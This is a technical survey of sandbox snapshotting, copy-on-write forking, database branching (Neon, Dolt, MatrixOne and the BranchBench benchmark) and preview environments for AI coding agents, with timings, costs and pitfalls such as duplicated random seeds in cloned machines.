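Checkpoint-lite, a prototype from Ang and colleagues at Columbia, also saves state by copy-on-write. It uses a component's built-in branching, such as database branches, where available and saves the rest at the operating-system level. Saving files alone took 66 milliseconds whatever their size, while saving 2 GB with containers took 11.21 seconds. For 1 GB of memory and files together, Checkpoint-lite took 1.46 seconds, compared with 8.84 seconds for the container tool Podman with CRIU.

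Saving the memory therefore takes most of the time. The results are preliminary, and Checkpoint-lite's 1.46 seconds is not directly comparable with DeltaBox's 10.83 milliseconds. Checkpoint-lite's figure is for saving a full gigabyte, while DeltaBox's is an average over small steps, with writing to disk deferred.

DeltaBox needs an extra kernel module, and microVMs need access to the processor's virtualisation features, but a company's shared servers may allow neither. NVIDIA's *TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids both requirements by building on gVisor, whose Sentry already keeps the record of every process, open file and network connection in its own memory. To fork a container, the system duplicates that record and marks the programs' memory as copy-on-write. It copies all the threads, which avoids the main limitation of `fork`, and it needs no administrator rights.

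The team tested TimeTravelContainer on chip-design software, which takes a long time to load and holds many gigabytes in memory. The usual way to duplicate a session in one such program, Innovus, is to save it to disk and load it into a new process. For a design called Ariane133, that took 86.5 seconds, including 75.1 seconds of loading. TimeTravelContainer forked the running session in 1.03 seconds. On a larger design, the time fell from 185.7 seconds to 3.01.

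Forking also saved memory. Six separate Ariane133 sessions needed 25.1 GB, while six forks needed 7.5 GB. After every session had made edits and run checks, the totals rose to 27.9 GB and 12.2 GB. For the larger design, the saving shrank from 72% to 34% as the copies diverged. A developer who plans only for the memory used at the time of the fork may therefore run out later.

These comparisons are with Innovus's own save and load, so they don't show whether TimeTravelContainer is faster than E2B or DeltaBox. Guo and colleagues also wrongly describe E2B as saving files without live memory. E2B's snapshots include memory, and Dong and colleagues timed them.

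Faster forking matters only if loading is a large part of the job. In the agent system that uses Innovus, routing the chip's wires still takes minutes and accounts for most of the total time. In a second system, the old method restarted a layout checker for every candidate repair, and forking cut ten rounds on the largest design from 23.7 hours to 2.5. The tests replayed fixed commands without a language model, so in real use the model's response time would add to both totals.

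### One snapshot, many identical machines

Suppose the shop starts its web server in a microVM, takes a snapshot and resumes the snapshot ten times, once per agent. Brooker (2022), an AWS engineer, explains that such clones begin with the same memory and even the same processor registers. This saves start-up time, but some of the data in that memory was supposed to be unique.

Random numbers are the best-known case. Programs usually produce them with a formula that turns a secret starting value, the seed, into a long sequence. If the web server chose its seed before the snapshot, all ten copies produce the same sequence of "random" numbers, so ten test orders could get the same order number.

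A shop often attaches a random token to each charge so that the payment company can recognise a repeated request and avoid charging twice. If two clones send different charges with the same token to a shared test account, the company may treat the second as a repeat and ignore it, leaving the second agent to look for a bug in working payment code. The damage is worse in encryption, because some common methods are secure only if a program never uses certain numbers twice with the same key.

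Network connections don't survive cloning either. The email provider's server had a connection to one machine, and now ten machines try to use it. The clones may also have identical network addresses, according to *#snapsafety* (FOSDEM 2024), a set of slides from AWS.

A restored machine's clock may still show the time of the snapshot, which can make the machine accept a password or certificate that has expired. Moving the clock forward can also cause problems. Firecracker's 2026 release notes describe a bug in the clock that programs use to measure elapsed time. On some machines, restoring a snapshot moved this clock forward by the snapshot's full age. If the snapshot was three days old, a program in the middle of a 30-second wait would resume as if three days had passed.

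The AWS engineers described most of these problems in 2021 and proposed two remedies for Linux. The first would let a program mark the memory holding its seed so that the kernel erased it before a snapshot. On resuming, the program would find the seed missing and fetch a new one. The second was a counter that changes after a restore. Programs could check the counter or wait for it to change. This proposal built on Microsoft's VM Generation ID, a random identifier that the monitor changes whenever someone clones a machine or restores it to an earlier state.

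Linux adopted a narrower solution. By 2022 its kernel used the identifier to reseed its own random-number generator, but Chalios (2022) pointed out in *#snapsafe* that other generators and stored identifiers remained the same in every clone. Amazon's engineers were still working on the problem in January 2026, when Itazuri (2026), in *ptp*, submitted the seventh version of a change that would let Linux receive a notification and a new generation number after a restore. Firecracker 1.15 added its side of the mechanism, but not the data a guest needs to correct its clock.

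For now, AWS leaves part of the job to its customers. *Working with snapshots* tells them to create identifiers, secrets and random values after a machine starts. AWS also supplies a version of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, modified to work with snapshots. When a new machine starts, AWS calls the customer's code through the `/run` hook and passes it an ID for that machine. The shop could use this hook to choose a new seed and open new connections. AWS's *Best practices for Lambda MicroVMs* recommends a second hook, `/resume`, for checking connections and stored data after a pause, though AWS's own client libraries usually reconnect automatically.

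A notification can't fix a number that a program has already generated. If the web server picks an order number before the snapshot and writes it to the database after, every clone writes the same number, even if it reseeds in between. The 2021 paper concludes that something outside the program has to hold back traffic and other side effects until the refresh finishes.

DeltaBox's method can also bypass these notifications. It forks a process inside a virtual machine that keeps running, so the machine's identifier shouldn't change. Linux has had a separate way to erase a seed in a forked process since 2017, but only some random-number generators use it. NumPy's global generator, common in Python data work, doesn't reseed itself after a fork. Two attempts meant to use different random samples may therefore use the same ones.

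### Paying for agents that are waiting

Agents spend much of their time waiting for a person to answer a question. A service could delete each machine after a time limit, but it may not be clear when a job is over. Cortex gives the example of moving the Bun project to the programming language Rust, which took 11 days. AWS's eight-hour limit would interrupt that job dozens of times.

Cortex wanted users to be able to return months later, so it had to make its 144 GiB snapshots smaller. It now divides each disk into 16 MiB chunks and stores identical chunks only once. A new machine gets a list of the chunks in the base image and downloads each one when it first needs it. If an agent changes twenty chunks, its next snapshot adds at most 320 MiB. Scattered edits add a lot of storage for their size, since changing a single byte creates a new 16 MiB chunk.

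Cortex also uses copy-on-write for memory, so machines made from the same image share unchanged memory on each host. In a test, three guests used 35% of the memory that three separate copies would have needed, close to the ideal of a third. This small test doesn't establish the company's main claim, that one machine can run thousands of agents, and guests will share less memory as their agents do more work.

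The larger saving probably comes from removing idle machines. Cortex illustrates this with 18 sessions, six of them active, on hosts that cost $0.80 an hour and hold six sessions each. Keeping all 18 running takes three hosts, or $2.40 an hour. Moving the 12 idle sessions to storage cuts this to one host, or $0.80 an hour plus the cost of storage.

### Disks that outlast the machine

Bhardwaj's design for OpenAI's scale separates saving the disk from saving the memory. A disk snapshot lets the service rebuild an agent's files on another host after a breakdown or during an upgrade. He mentions a Codex run of about three days. Losing that much work would also waste the expensive model time spent on it.

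When the service restores only the disk, it starts a new machine from that disk. The agent loses its Python session, but no old session state can conflict with the restored files. New processes also get new seeds, although identifiers stored on the disk will still be duplicates.

He outlines two ways to save. In the first, the harness (the program that runs the model and its tools) asks for a save at chosen moments. The service finds the disk blocks that have changed since the last snapshot, compresses them and uploads them. It can return a snapshot number before the upload finishes, so the agent doesn't have to wait. If the host fails in that interval, no other host can restore the snapshot, even though the harness has its number. Before a risky step, it would be safer to wait for the upload.

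In the second approach, the machine's disk is backed by remote storage. Every write goes first to a nearby cache and then to a service such as Amazon's S3, so the harness doesn't need a separate save step. This protects the work if the host fails, but not from the agent itself. If the agent deletes a file, it is deleted from the remote copy too, unless the service keeps older versions.

In a fleet, one scheduler manages many hosts and also has to choose where to restore a machine. A series of incremental snapshots forms layers, and a host needs all of them to rebuild the disk. If one host already has every layer in its cache, the scheduler should choose it, because the others would have to download the layers they lack. To supply new machines, the service can keep some running in reserve, which is quick but uses memory and processor time, or start each one from a memory snapshot when a request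 arrives. Bhardwaj suggests combining the two, with a small reserve that the service refills from snapshots. Each machine started from a shared memory snapshot would then need new random seeds and connections before an agent uses it.

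## Neon's database branches and the BranchBench tests

A snapshot of an agent's machine doesn't include a database that runs elsewhere, as most production databases do. Neon, which the data company Databricks bought in 2025, built its PostgreSQL service so that customers can branch a database of any size in seconds. *BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Columbia University, tested whether Neon and five alternatives could keep up with agents that create hundreds of branches, and found that none of the six finished all the work.

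### Where a Neon branch begins

According to Databricks' *Lakebase architecture*, an ordinary PostgreSQL server keeps its data on disk in two forms. The write-ahead log lists every change in order, and the server adds each change there before confirming it to the user. The data files hold the current version of each page, an 8 KB block of rows, so a query can find a row without reading the log. When a row changes, the server eventually overwrites the page that holds it.

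Neon never overwrites a page. Neon's *The lakebase architecture* divides the work between separate machines:

- The compute is a PostgreSQL server that runs the queries. It keeps recently used pages in memory and on a local disk, but Neon can delete it at any time without losing data.
- The safekeepers store the log. The compute sends them every change, and a transaction counts as committed once a majority of them have it.
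- The pageserver builds pages from the log and later saves them to cheap cloud storage.

The log's records are numbered in increasing order, so each number marks a point in the database's history. A branch starts at one of these points. *Deep dive into Neon storage engine* (Linnakangas, 2023) describes a new branch as empty, with a parent, a starting point and a separate log for its own later changes. The starting point can be in the past, as long as Neon still has the history for it.

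Suppose page 7 of the shop's customer table contains the row for a customer called Marie, and the agent's branch begins at position 1,100.

| Position | Where Neon keeps it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Production's history | A complete image of page 7 |
| 1,040 | Production's log | Marie changes her phone number |
| 1,120 | The branch's log | The agent sets Marie's language to French |
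| 1,150 | Production's log | Marie changes her address |

When the agent looks up Marie, the branch's compute first checks its own memory and disk. If page 7 isn't there, it requests the page from the pageserver, which rebuilds it:

1. It finds the language change in the branch's log.
2. It goes back to production's history before position 1,100, where it finds the new phone number and, before that, the complete image.
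3. It applies the two changes to the image in order and returns the page.

The agent sees Marie's new phone number and her language, but her old address, because she changed the address after the branch began. A query on production returns the new phone number and address, but no language.

A page with many changes since its last image takes longer to rebuild, so Neon makes new images in the background. Once a compute has fetched a page, it can reread that page from its own cache. Ang and colleagues expect the first read of a page to be slowest on a branch with a long history.

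Each branch also has its own compute, so a slow query on the agent's branch doesn't take processor time from the shop's customers. By default, Neon stops a compute after five minutes without activity and restarts it at the next query, typically within a few hundred milliseconds. Separate compute makes queries on a branch fast but limits how many branches can run at once.

### Block copies and Dolt's tree

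Xata and Tiger Data, another PostgreSQL host, make their copies one level lower, in the storage system underneath the database. That system shares and copies disk blocks without distinguishing the pages or rows in them. PostgreSQL itself needs no changes, but if a storage block is larger than a database page, changing one row can copy several pages' worth of data. The host also has to start a new database server for every branch, as Neon does.

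Dolt takes its design from Git. It sorts a table's rows by key, cuts them into chunks and names each chunk by its hash, a short code computed from the contents. A node above the chunks lists their hashes and has its own hash, and higher levels of nodes repeat this up to a single root that identifies the whole database. A branch is a pointer to a root, so creating a branch takes almost no work.

If the agent changes Marie's row, Dolt writes a new chunk and new versions of the nodes above it. The rest of the tree stays shared. When Dolt compares two branches, it can skip any part of the tree where the hashes match, which makes comparisons fast and helps with merging.

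All of Dolt's branches run in a single server process, so a new branch doesn't have to wait for a server to start, but it gets no extra processing power. Dolt uses MySQL's dialect of SQL. Its maker, DoltHub, also develops a PostgreSQL version called Doltgres, which the Columbia group tested under the name Dolt.

### What Neon and Databricks promise

Databricks sells the same engine under the name Lakebase. Writing for Databricks in *Database Branching in Postgres*, Pierce says agents can create a database for a single task and shut it down afterwards. If an agent damages the data, she says, one call to the service rolls it back. She also claims that a branch changing 50 MB of a 500 GB database needs roughly 50 MB of extra storage.

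Neon's *Build versioning / checkpoints for your agent* recommends that services that build apps with an agent take a database snapshot after each change and record which version of the code it belongs to. A user who returns to an earlier version of the code then gets the matching database as well. In May 2026, Neon raised the limit on manual snapshots from 10 per project to 100 on its paid plans. A service following this advice would still have to start deleting snapshots after 100 changes. The same update let agents branch from any existing branch through Neon's connector for AI tools, so an agent can copy its own work before a risky step.

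Neon also said in that update that creating a branch takes milliseconds and that no other PostgreSQL provider offers this. The second claim seems to conflict with the fact that Xata and Tiger Data also branch without copying the data, though their branches took much longer to create in the Columbia tests.

SiliconANGLE (2026) reported Databricks' claim that agents now create 80% of new databases and 97% of testing and development environments. SaaStr's *10 Interesting Learnings from Databricks’ State of AI Agents 2026* specifies that the 80% refers to databases on Neon in October 2025, up from 0.1% two years earlier. CRN's *Databricks $1B Neon Buy To Build World’s ‘Best Postgres’ Tech, CEOs Explain* already put the share at over 80% in its coverage of the 2025 acquisition, so most of the growth had happened by then.

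These are a company's counts of its own customers. App-building services such as Replit, which has used Neon, can create a database for every new app, and an app abandoned after ten minutes counts as much as a busy shop. The 80% supports the claim that agents create a lot of databases, but it is weak evidence on whether they create hundreds of branches of the same one, which is what BranchBench tests.

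### The BranchBench workloads

The Columbia group ran its tests in March 2026 and published them in April. No language model takes part. Instead, worker programs run prepared SQL commands on the database of an imaginary wholesaler, which has customers, orders, stock and warehouses. Each worker repeats a loop:

1. **Branch:** choose an existing branch, fork it and connect to the new one.
2. **Mutate:** change the tables or the data.
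3. **Evaluate:** run queries that check or score the result.
4. **Prune:** delete the branch, with a probability that depends on the workload.

The five workloads use this loop differently.

- In software development, each worker adds a column for a customer's loyalty tier, fills it in and counts the customers in each tier. It keeps about nine branches in ten.
- Failure reproduction searches for the transaction that caused an error. The worker forks an old state, replays part of the log, checks for the error and deletes the branch. By halving the range each time, an agent could search 1,000 transactions with about ten branches.
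- In data cleaning, the workers try different repairs, such as setting missing balances to zero or deleting those customers, and compare the results.
- Monte Carlo tree search works much like the bug-fixing search in the DeltaBox tests. In the paper's example, each level of the tree assigns one order to a warehouse, and a query adds up the cost.
- Simulation starts 1,000 workers at once. Each makes 50 random changes to its own branch, such as new orders, and measures the outcome. The benchmark then averages the results.

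Each system had two hours per workload. Neon and Dolt got furthest among the products built for branching:

| Workload | Workers × steps each | Steps finished by Neon | Steps finished by Dolt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software development | 5 × 20 | 25 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Failure reproduction | 1 × 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Data cleaning | 10 × 20 | 26 of 200 | 200 of 200 |
| Tree search | 10 × 100 | 33 of 1,000 | 170 of 1,000 |
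| Simulation | 1,000 × 1 | 348 of 1,000 | Unknown |

Tiger Data completed only failure reproduction. In data cleaning it completed 16 of 200 steps, and undocumented request limits stopped most of its other runs. Xata completed nothing, but this is weak evidence about its technology because Xata's staff disabled the researchers' access during the experiments. Ang and colleagues thought Xata should have managed failure reproduction. In a separate test, both took far longer than the other systems to create a branch.

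The last two systems were features of ordinary PostgreSQL: the file-cloning option in version 18, and a transaction with savepoints, which are markers that the user can return to within the transaction. Both completed failure reproduction and the simulation workload, which Neon and Dolt had failed. A simulated trial doesn't need its branch afterwards, so a worker can make the changes inside a transaction, run the query and cancel everything. Both features failed the other three workloads, which keep most of their branches. With a transaction, a worker can return to an earlier state only by discarding the current one. The cloning option can keep many copies at once, but it can't copy a database while anyone is connected to it.

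### Why Neon stopped at step 33 and Dolt at step 170

Neon ran the first steps of the tree search quickly and then reached its limit of 20 active branches. The search deletes only one branch in ten, so it would have 20 left after about 22 steps. From then on, Neon rejected requests to start more computes. The benchmark recorded those steps as failures and continued, so giving Neon more time would not have helped much.

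Dolt had no such limit but ran out of time. It finished 170 steps in two hours, an average of one every 42 seconds. Each of the ten workers took about seven minutes per step, mostly to read data.

In timings of single operations, Neon was up to 25 times slower than Dolt at creating a branch and up to 1,500 times slower at switching to one. Neon has to register each branch with its central service and start a database server, while Dolt only updates a pointer. Neon's claim that branching takes milliseconds is consistent with these timings if it covers creating the branch but not getting the server ready.

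Dolt was 5 to 4,000 times slower than Neon at reads. Ang and colleagues attribute this to Dolt's tree, which every query has to go through and which they say grows as branches and changes accumulate. But in one of their own tests, adding branches didn't slow down a single worker reading from one branch on either system, which casts doubt on that explanation. When several branches were busy at once, Dolt's total read speed stopped rising at four branches, because they all shared one server.

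### DoltHub's reply

Responding in June, DoltHub (2026) welcomed the workloads and accepted that its storage has a higher overhead than PostgreSQL's, but wrote that there was "no good excuse" for a 4,000-fold gap. It said most of its slower queries were within a factor of two to five. It also objected that BranchBench compares branches by connecting to each one separately, although Dolt can query several branches in a single command.

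Three weeks later, DoltHub's *BranchBench Performance Update* (2026) traced much of the problem to ordinary faults in how Doltgres plans a query. One slow test read about 100 neighbouring rows from a table of 150,000 orders. Doltgres took 1,032 milliseconds, while PostgreSQL took 1.5. The query compared three columns as a group, and Doltgres failed to match that comparison to the index covering them, so it read the entire table every time. After a fix, Doltgres took 1.58 milliseconds, about 5% more than PostgreSQL.

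The simulation's scoring query was harder to fix. It matches order lines with stock, and Doltgres looked up the stock separately for each line. The query took 44.5 seconds, compared with 0.2 in PostgreSQL. DoltHub changed the method and cut the time to 4 seconds, still about 18 times slower than PostgreSQL. DoltHub expects further gains to come mainly from reading the disk more efficiently. It also notes that PostgreSQL splits this query between several processes, which Doltgres can't yet do.

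These are a vendor's tests of single queries, but the explanation is specific and the faults had nothing to do with branching. The 4,000-fold figure is therefore out of date as a measure of Dolt, and it was never good evidence that lightweight branches require slow reads. How far Dolt would now get in the 1,000-step search is unknown. The DAP Lab, the Columbia group behind the benchmark, still listed the April results in July.

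### How fair was the comparison?

The researchers couldn't get Neon's open-source version to run reliably, so they used the company's hosted service over a network. They ran Dolt on a rented server in the same Amazon region, with 16 virtual processors and 32 GB of memory. In *BranchBench*, a shorter workshop paper from May, Ang, Weldon and colleagues (2026) say that this was not an "apples-to-apples deployment".

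The set-up hurt Neon in some tests and helped it in others. Every query and every request to create a branch had to cross the network to Neon's central service, so Dolt was faster at looking up single rows. But Neon gave each branch its own compute, while Dolt's branches shared one machine, so Neon had more hardware for heavy queries from many branches.

Ang and colleagues argue that the main bottlenecks would remain without the network delay. That seems right for the limit of 20 branches and the time Neon needs to start a compute. But the exact ratios, such as 1,500, come from these two deployments and could change a lot if both systems ran on the same hardware.

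The workloads are also a forecast. The DAP Lab acknowledges that production agents don't yet put this much strain on a database, and that many create one branch to test one change, as a person would. Its main evidence that agents will branch more is that tree search, which tries alternative actions, raised the success rate on a set of command-line tasks called Terminal-Bench from 3.4% to 30.6%. That result doesn't establish that an agent changing a shop's database would gain as much.

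BranchBench also creates all its branches from one starting state, and no other users change the database during the test, so the results don't measure drift.

### A database that ran all five workloads

In September 2026, Gou, Zhang and colleagues reported in *Git4Data* that they had run all five workloads on MatrixOne, a database made by MatrixOrigin, where most of the team work. MatrixOne never changes a stored file, so it can branch a table by copying just the list of its files. Branching a table of about 34 GB this way took 0.2 seconds and 314 KB. In the simulation, 1,000 agents finished in 400 seconds on MatrixOne, while Dolt failed to finish in two hours.

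The other four workloads differed from the ones Neon and Dolt had failed. Gou and colleagues used five agents with 20 steps each, so their tree search had 100 steps instead of 1,000. MatrixOne finished it in about 40 seconds, on a database of some 47 million rows. Dolt finished in about 410 seconds, or roughly 4 seconds per step, compared with 42 in the Columbia test. The workload, the hardware and possibly the edition of Dolt were different, so it isn't clear how much of that improvement came from Dolt itself.

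The simulation result is more impressive because it kept the original number of agents. It suggests that a database can create a thousand branches with little overhead. Gou and colleagues, who didn't test Neon, say the next bottleneck is the agents competing for the same processors and disks.

### Current limits

Neon's price list, last updated in November 2026, allows up to 5,000 branches per project on paid plans, though stored branches aren't necessarily running. In May 2025, Neon's *Manage branches* gave a default limit of 20 active computes, not counting the main branch's. A year later, Microsoft's *Manage projects* gave the same number for Lakebase and a maximum of 500 branches. Neon calls its limit soft, but the Columbia group reached it even on the most expensive plan.

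This is enough for twenty agents with one branch each. An agent running a tree search could stop the computes of branches it isn't using, but it would have to wait for a restart whenever it returned to a stopped branch.

### What the branches cost

Neon charges $0.106 per hour for each unit of compute on its Launch plan and $0.222 on its Scale plan. A unit has about 4 GB of memory, and the smallest compute size is a quarter of a unit. If ten of the shop's agents each use the smallest size for two hours, they use 5 unit-hours in total, which cost $0.53 on Launch or $1.11 on Scale.

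The price depends on whether the computes go to sleep, which they do after five idle minutes. If the agent starts a copy of the shop's email worker, which checks the branch for new orders every minute, and doesn't stop it, the compute stays awake and the branch costs about $19 over a month on the Launch plan.

The branches themselves cost little. Neon's Launch plan includes 10 per project and its Scale plan includes 25, and each extra branch costs $1.50 a month, billed hourly. On Launch, a search that kept 1,000 branches running for an hour would cost about $27 for compute and $2 for the extra branches, if Neon lifted its limit on active computes.

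Ang and colleagues warn that long-lived branches can increase storage use, because Neon has to keep the old data they still read. On Lakebase, a developer can set a branch to expire within 30 days, according to Databricks' *Manage branches*. But a branch with children can't expire, so expiration doesn't clean up the inner branches of a search tree.

The 43-fold storage figure comes from BranchBench's software development workload, where Neon used 4.0 GB and Dolt 93.1 MB. The workload fills in the new loyalty column for existing customers. PostgreSQL writes a new version of every row it updates, so the update changes most of the table's pages, and the branch can no longer share them with its parent. The shop's agent would do the same when it filled in `preferred_language`, so Pierce's estimate of 50 MB of storage for 50 MB of changes is too low for this kind of job.

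Neon had also finished only a quarter of the steps, so the difference per finished step was even larger. But Neon's usage figures start 15 minutes into a run and then update once an hour. Ang and colleagues trust them only to the nearest order of magnitude. In two other workloads, Dolt used more storage than Neon, partly because it keeps the history of deleted branches. Dolt also writes a new column's default value into every row, which PostgreSQL avoids.

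Neon charges $0.35 per GB per month, so the 4.0 GB would cost $1.40 a month. But if ten agents each rewrite the shop's 30 GB of customer data and indexes, the extra 300 GB would cost $105 a month, or about $3.50 if the shop deletes the branches after a day.

### When one branch per task is enough

An agent that works on one version of the data at a time needs only one branch. The shop's language agent can add its column, fill it in, run the tests and fix what fails on the same branch. Creating the branch and starting its compute may take several seconds, but that hardly matters in a task that lasts an hour. Neon suits this kind of agent because its queries run at nearly the speed of ordinary PostgreSQL.

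Even a slower service may be fast enough, since a developer waiting for a code review probably won't notice if a branch takes a minute to create. Xata, which is joining the database company ClickHouse, uses the example of 100 code changes a day against a 100 GB database. It assumes that each branch changes 3 GB and runs for five minutes, so the branches add 300 GB, compared with 10,000 GB for full copies.

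The agent needs a second branch to compare two ways of guessing a customer's language. If it only needs to count the rows an update would change, it can run the update in a transaction on its own branch and roll the transaction back.

Hundreds of branches become useful when the agent can score each result automatically. In BranchBench's warehouse problem, it can do this with a query that adds up the cost of each plan. The shop's agent can't check its guesses this way. It could try a hundred rules for choosing a language, but no database query would show whether Marie reads French.

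## A temporary running copy of the application for each proposed change

To judge the language feature, someone has to place an order as Marie and check the page and email she would get, which requires running the new code. A preview environment is a temporary running copy of an application, built for one proposed change. Developers usually propose a change by opening a pull request, a page on a site such as GitHub where colleagues can read the edits on a branch and comment before anyone merges it.

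### One pull request, from push to deletion

Suppose the shop runs its website on Vercel, a hosting company, and its database on Neon. According to Vercel's *Environments* and Neon's *Connecting with the Vercel-Managed Integration*, the agent's change goes through these steps:

1. The agent pushes its branch, `customer-language`, to GitHub and opens a pull request. Vercel starts a preview deployment for a push to any branch except the production one.
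2. Vercel sends Neon a webhook, an automatic request that tells another service that something has happened. Neon creates a database branch called `preview/customer-language`.
3. Neon returns the new branch's address and password. Vercel passes them to this deployment as environment variables, which are settings that a program reads from the machine it runs on.
4. Vercel runs the build command. If the shop has set this to `npx prisma migrate deploy && npm run build`, it applies the agent's migration to the database branch and then builds the site.
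5. Vercel posts a link in the pull request. One address always shows this exact commit. Another, such as `shop-git-customer-language-acme.vercel.app`, shows the latest version of the branch.
6. The agent, the automated tests and a colleague try out the site at that address.
7. The colleague merges the pull request. Vercel builds the site again with the production variables and points the shop's public address at the new build.

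Step 6 needs some preparation because visitors must log in with a Vercel account by default. An agent that sends plain web requests gets a login page or an error. Vercel's *Automated & Agent Access* recommends giving each agent or test system its own secret to send with its requests. Tests that click through the site in a real browser also need a cookie, or Vercel will block them on the second page.

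Step 1 has one dangerous exception. The first deployment of a new Vercel project is always a production deployment, even if the agent runs `vercel deploy --target=preview`, and it builds with the production variables.

The database branch remains for a while after the change is merged. With the integration described above, Neon deletes it when Vercel removes the preview, by default after six months. Neon's second integration deletes the branch once the git branch has been merged or deleted, but only when someone next creates a preview, so if the shop merges its last change before Christmas, that copy of the customer table will still be there when work starts again in January. Hosting from Laravel, the maker of a popular web framework, removes the whole preview when the pull request closes.

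### What a running copy adds to reading the code

A reviewer who reads the agent's edits can check that the code passes `preferred_language` to the email template. They probably won't notice that the German text is too long for its button, or that a customer who switches language during checkout loses their basket. Both are obvious to someone clicking through the preview. An end-to-end test, a script that operates the site in a browser as a customer would, can repeat the same clicks after every push.

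The preview also tests the migration on real rows. Suppose the migration makes the delivery country compulsory, and 300 customers from the shop's early years don't have one. PostgreSQL would reject the change on the database branch, and the build would fail before the change affected any customer.

This works only if the preview contains those customers. Supabase, another database host, by default builds previews from the project's migrations and an optional file of sample data. A developer who invents ten sample customers will probably give each of them a country. Neon copies the data, but always from the project's default branch. If the shop keeps its live data on a separate protected branch, its previews could contain outdated customer records or none.

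### Faults that pass the preview

Payment companies offer test systems that accept made-up cards. In Stripe's, no card network processes the payment, according to *Testing use cases*. If the database branch is a copy of production, Marie's row contains her real Stripe customer number, which doesn't exist in the test system, so her order fails. The agent might work around this by creating a new Stripe customer whenever a lookup fails. The preview then works, but in production a brief network error during the lookup would give Marie a second customer record without her saved card.

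Stripe's test system also doesn't email customers by default. If the live account sends receipts and the agent adds a receipt email to the application, the preview will produce only one email, but real customers will get two.

Paddle, another payment company, also handles refunds differently in its test system, which approves them automatically every ten minutes, while most live refunds need Paddle's approval. Code that treats a refund as failed after an hour and gives store credit instead would pass its tests there, but in production a customer whose refund took a day would get both the refund and the credit.

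**Incoming webhooks.** The payment company reports a completed payment by webhook, but the preview's login page blocks it. The shop can get the webhook past the login page by putting the secret in its address, but server logs may then record the secret. Even if webhooks get through, the preview can't reproduce long delivery delays. Paddle's test system tries to deliver a webhook three times within about two minutes, while the live system tries up to 60 times over two days. If the agent's code ignored webhooks more than an hour old to guard against fraud, no test would trigger that rule. After a two-hour outage, the live shop would discard the delayed payment notices and leave paid orders marked as unpaid.

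**Scheduled jobs.** Vercel's Cron Jobs, which it plans to replace, run only in production. In the Vercel forum thread *Workaround for CRON jobs on Preview*, andy-8337 complained about this and was told that hundreds of previews would each run up computing costs. Deno, another host, runs scheduled jobs on branch deployments. On Vercel, the agent has to test a job by opening its address, and a job can pass this test but never run in production. If the site is set to add a slash to the end of every address, a browser follows the redirect and the job runs, but the scheduler doesn't follow redirects. Vercel's *Managing Cron Jobs* warns that the failure won't appear in the logs.

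That limit also helps the shop, because if a nightly reminder job ran on every preview, ten previews could send Marie ten reminders.

A queue holds work for later, such as emails to send. Vercel's *Queues concepts* describes a default mode in which each message goes back to the deployment that created it, so a preview handles only its own messages. If a bug has left 200 order emails stuck in production, the agent can fix the bug and the preview can send a test email correctly. But after the merge, the 200 old messages still go to the old deployment, which still has the bug, until they expire, by default 24 hours after they entered the queue.

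A preview usually has one or two visitors, so it won't reveal problems that depend on real traffic, such as two customers being able to buy the last teapot at the same moment. It also hides the effect of a slow migration. If PostgreSQL has to rewrite the customer table, nobody else can use the table until it finishes. In production this stops every checkout that needs the table, but it goes unnoticed on the database branch because nobody is waiting there.

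The build command in step 4 is also risky in production. Unless the shop sets a different command there, Vercel runs the migration while the old site is still serving customers. If the agent has renamed the column `phone` to `mobile`, the old code breaks until the new build is live, and it stays broken if the build fails. Rocicorp, which makes a service for keeping apps in sync with a database, recommends a safer order to its users: add the new column first, switch the code over, and remove the old column later.

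**Other services.** A warehouse program that also reads `phone` would break, and a preview of the website would not show it. Some services stay shared unless a developer separates them. For example, Neon's integrations give each preview its own database but not its own file storage. A leftover setting can also point a preview at the production database.

The shop could catch some of these faults with a staged production deployment, which Vercel builds with the production variables and keeps off the public address until someone approves it. This would expose faults such as a password missing from the production settings because the agent had added it only to the preview settings. But the staged site uses the live database and payment account, so a test order placed there would be processed as a real one.

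### Copying everything or only the changed service

The shop has a website, an email worker and a database, so copying all three for each pull request is easy. A large company may run hundreds of services that call one another. It can still copy all of them, or it can run the normal version of every service on one shared group of machines, called a cluster, and add only the service that has changed.

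In a shared cluster, each test request carries a label, usually in an HTTP header. The cluster's routing software sends labelled requests for the changed service to the new version and all other requests for it to the normal version. Every service along the way has to copy the label onto the requests it makes. If one doesn't, the requests that follow go to the normal version, and the test may pass without reaching the change.

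Take a company with 50 services and 20 open pull requests, each changing one service:

- With full copies: 20 × 50 = 1,000 running services
- With a shared cluster: 50 + 20 = 70 running services

The shared cluster isolates changes much less than a full copy does. Its database, queues and caches normally serve everyone, so a migration that removes a column breaks all the other tests. A worker running old code may pick up a message that the new code put on a queue. One broken service can block all 20 pull requests. A full copy avoids these problems, but its services may be older than the ones in production, and somebody has to make sure all 50 can start on demand.

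A company can also combine the two by giving the changed service its own database branch within the shared cluster. But Rocicorp says its sync service doesn't work well with a separate database branch for each preview because each database typically needs its own cache server, and it allows previews to share one staging database instead.

Copying everything is better as long as the copy fits on one machine, especially for agents, which might otherwise try to fix each other's failures.

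### Prepared environments at Stripe and Ramp

A preview normally appears after the agent has pushed its work. Stripe and the finance software company Ramp instead give their agents a running environment from the start, so the agents can test their code before anyone else sees it.

Stripe's agents, which it calls minions, work on the same cloud machines as its engineers. According to Stripe's *Minions*, the company built these machines for people, before coding agents existed. It keeps a pool of them ready, with the code downloaded and the build caches filled, and aims to hand one over within 10 seconds with a recent copy of the main branch. The machines are in a test environment with no real user data or production services, and with restricted internet access. Stripe therefore lets minions run without asking for permission at each step.

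A Stripe minion runs quick checks on its own machine and then pushes its branch, which triggers the relevant tests from a suite of more than three million. If some fail, the minion gets one more attempt before a person takes over, because Stripe thinks further rounds aren't worth it.

Each session of Ramp's agent, Inspect, runs in a sandbox with its own database, cache, message queue and every other service an engineer would have locally, according to *How Ramp built a full context background coding agent on Modal* (Workman, 2026). Inspect can open the application in a browser and take screenshots before and after a change. Every 30 minutes, Ramp downloads its code again, installs the libraries, builds the project and saves a snapshot of the files. A new session starts from the latest snapshot and begins work within a few seconds. Its code is therefore up to about 30 minutes old, but Workman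 doesn't say how old the data is.

Both companies merge a lot of what these agents produce. At Stripe, people review and merge over 1,300 pull requests a week that contain no human-written code. These are a small part of Stripe's AI-assisted work. Its *Developer keynote* reported over 57,000 pull requests created with AI help in March 2026, about ten times the number of minion pull requests merged in a month.

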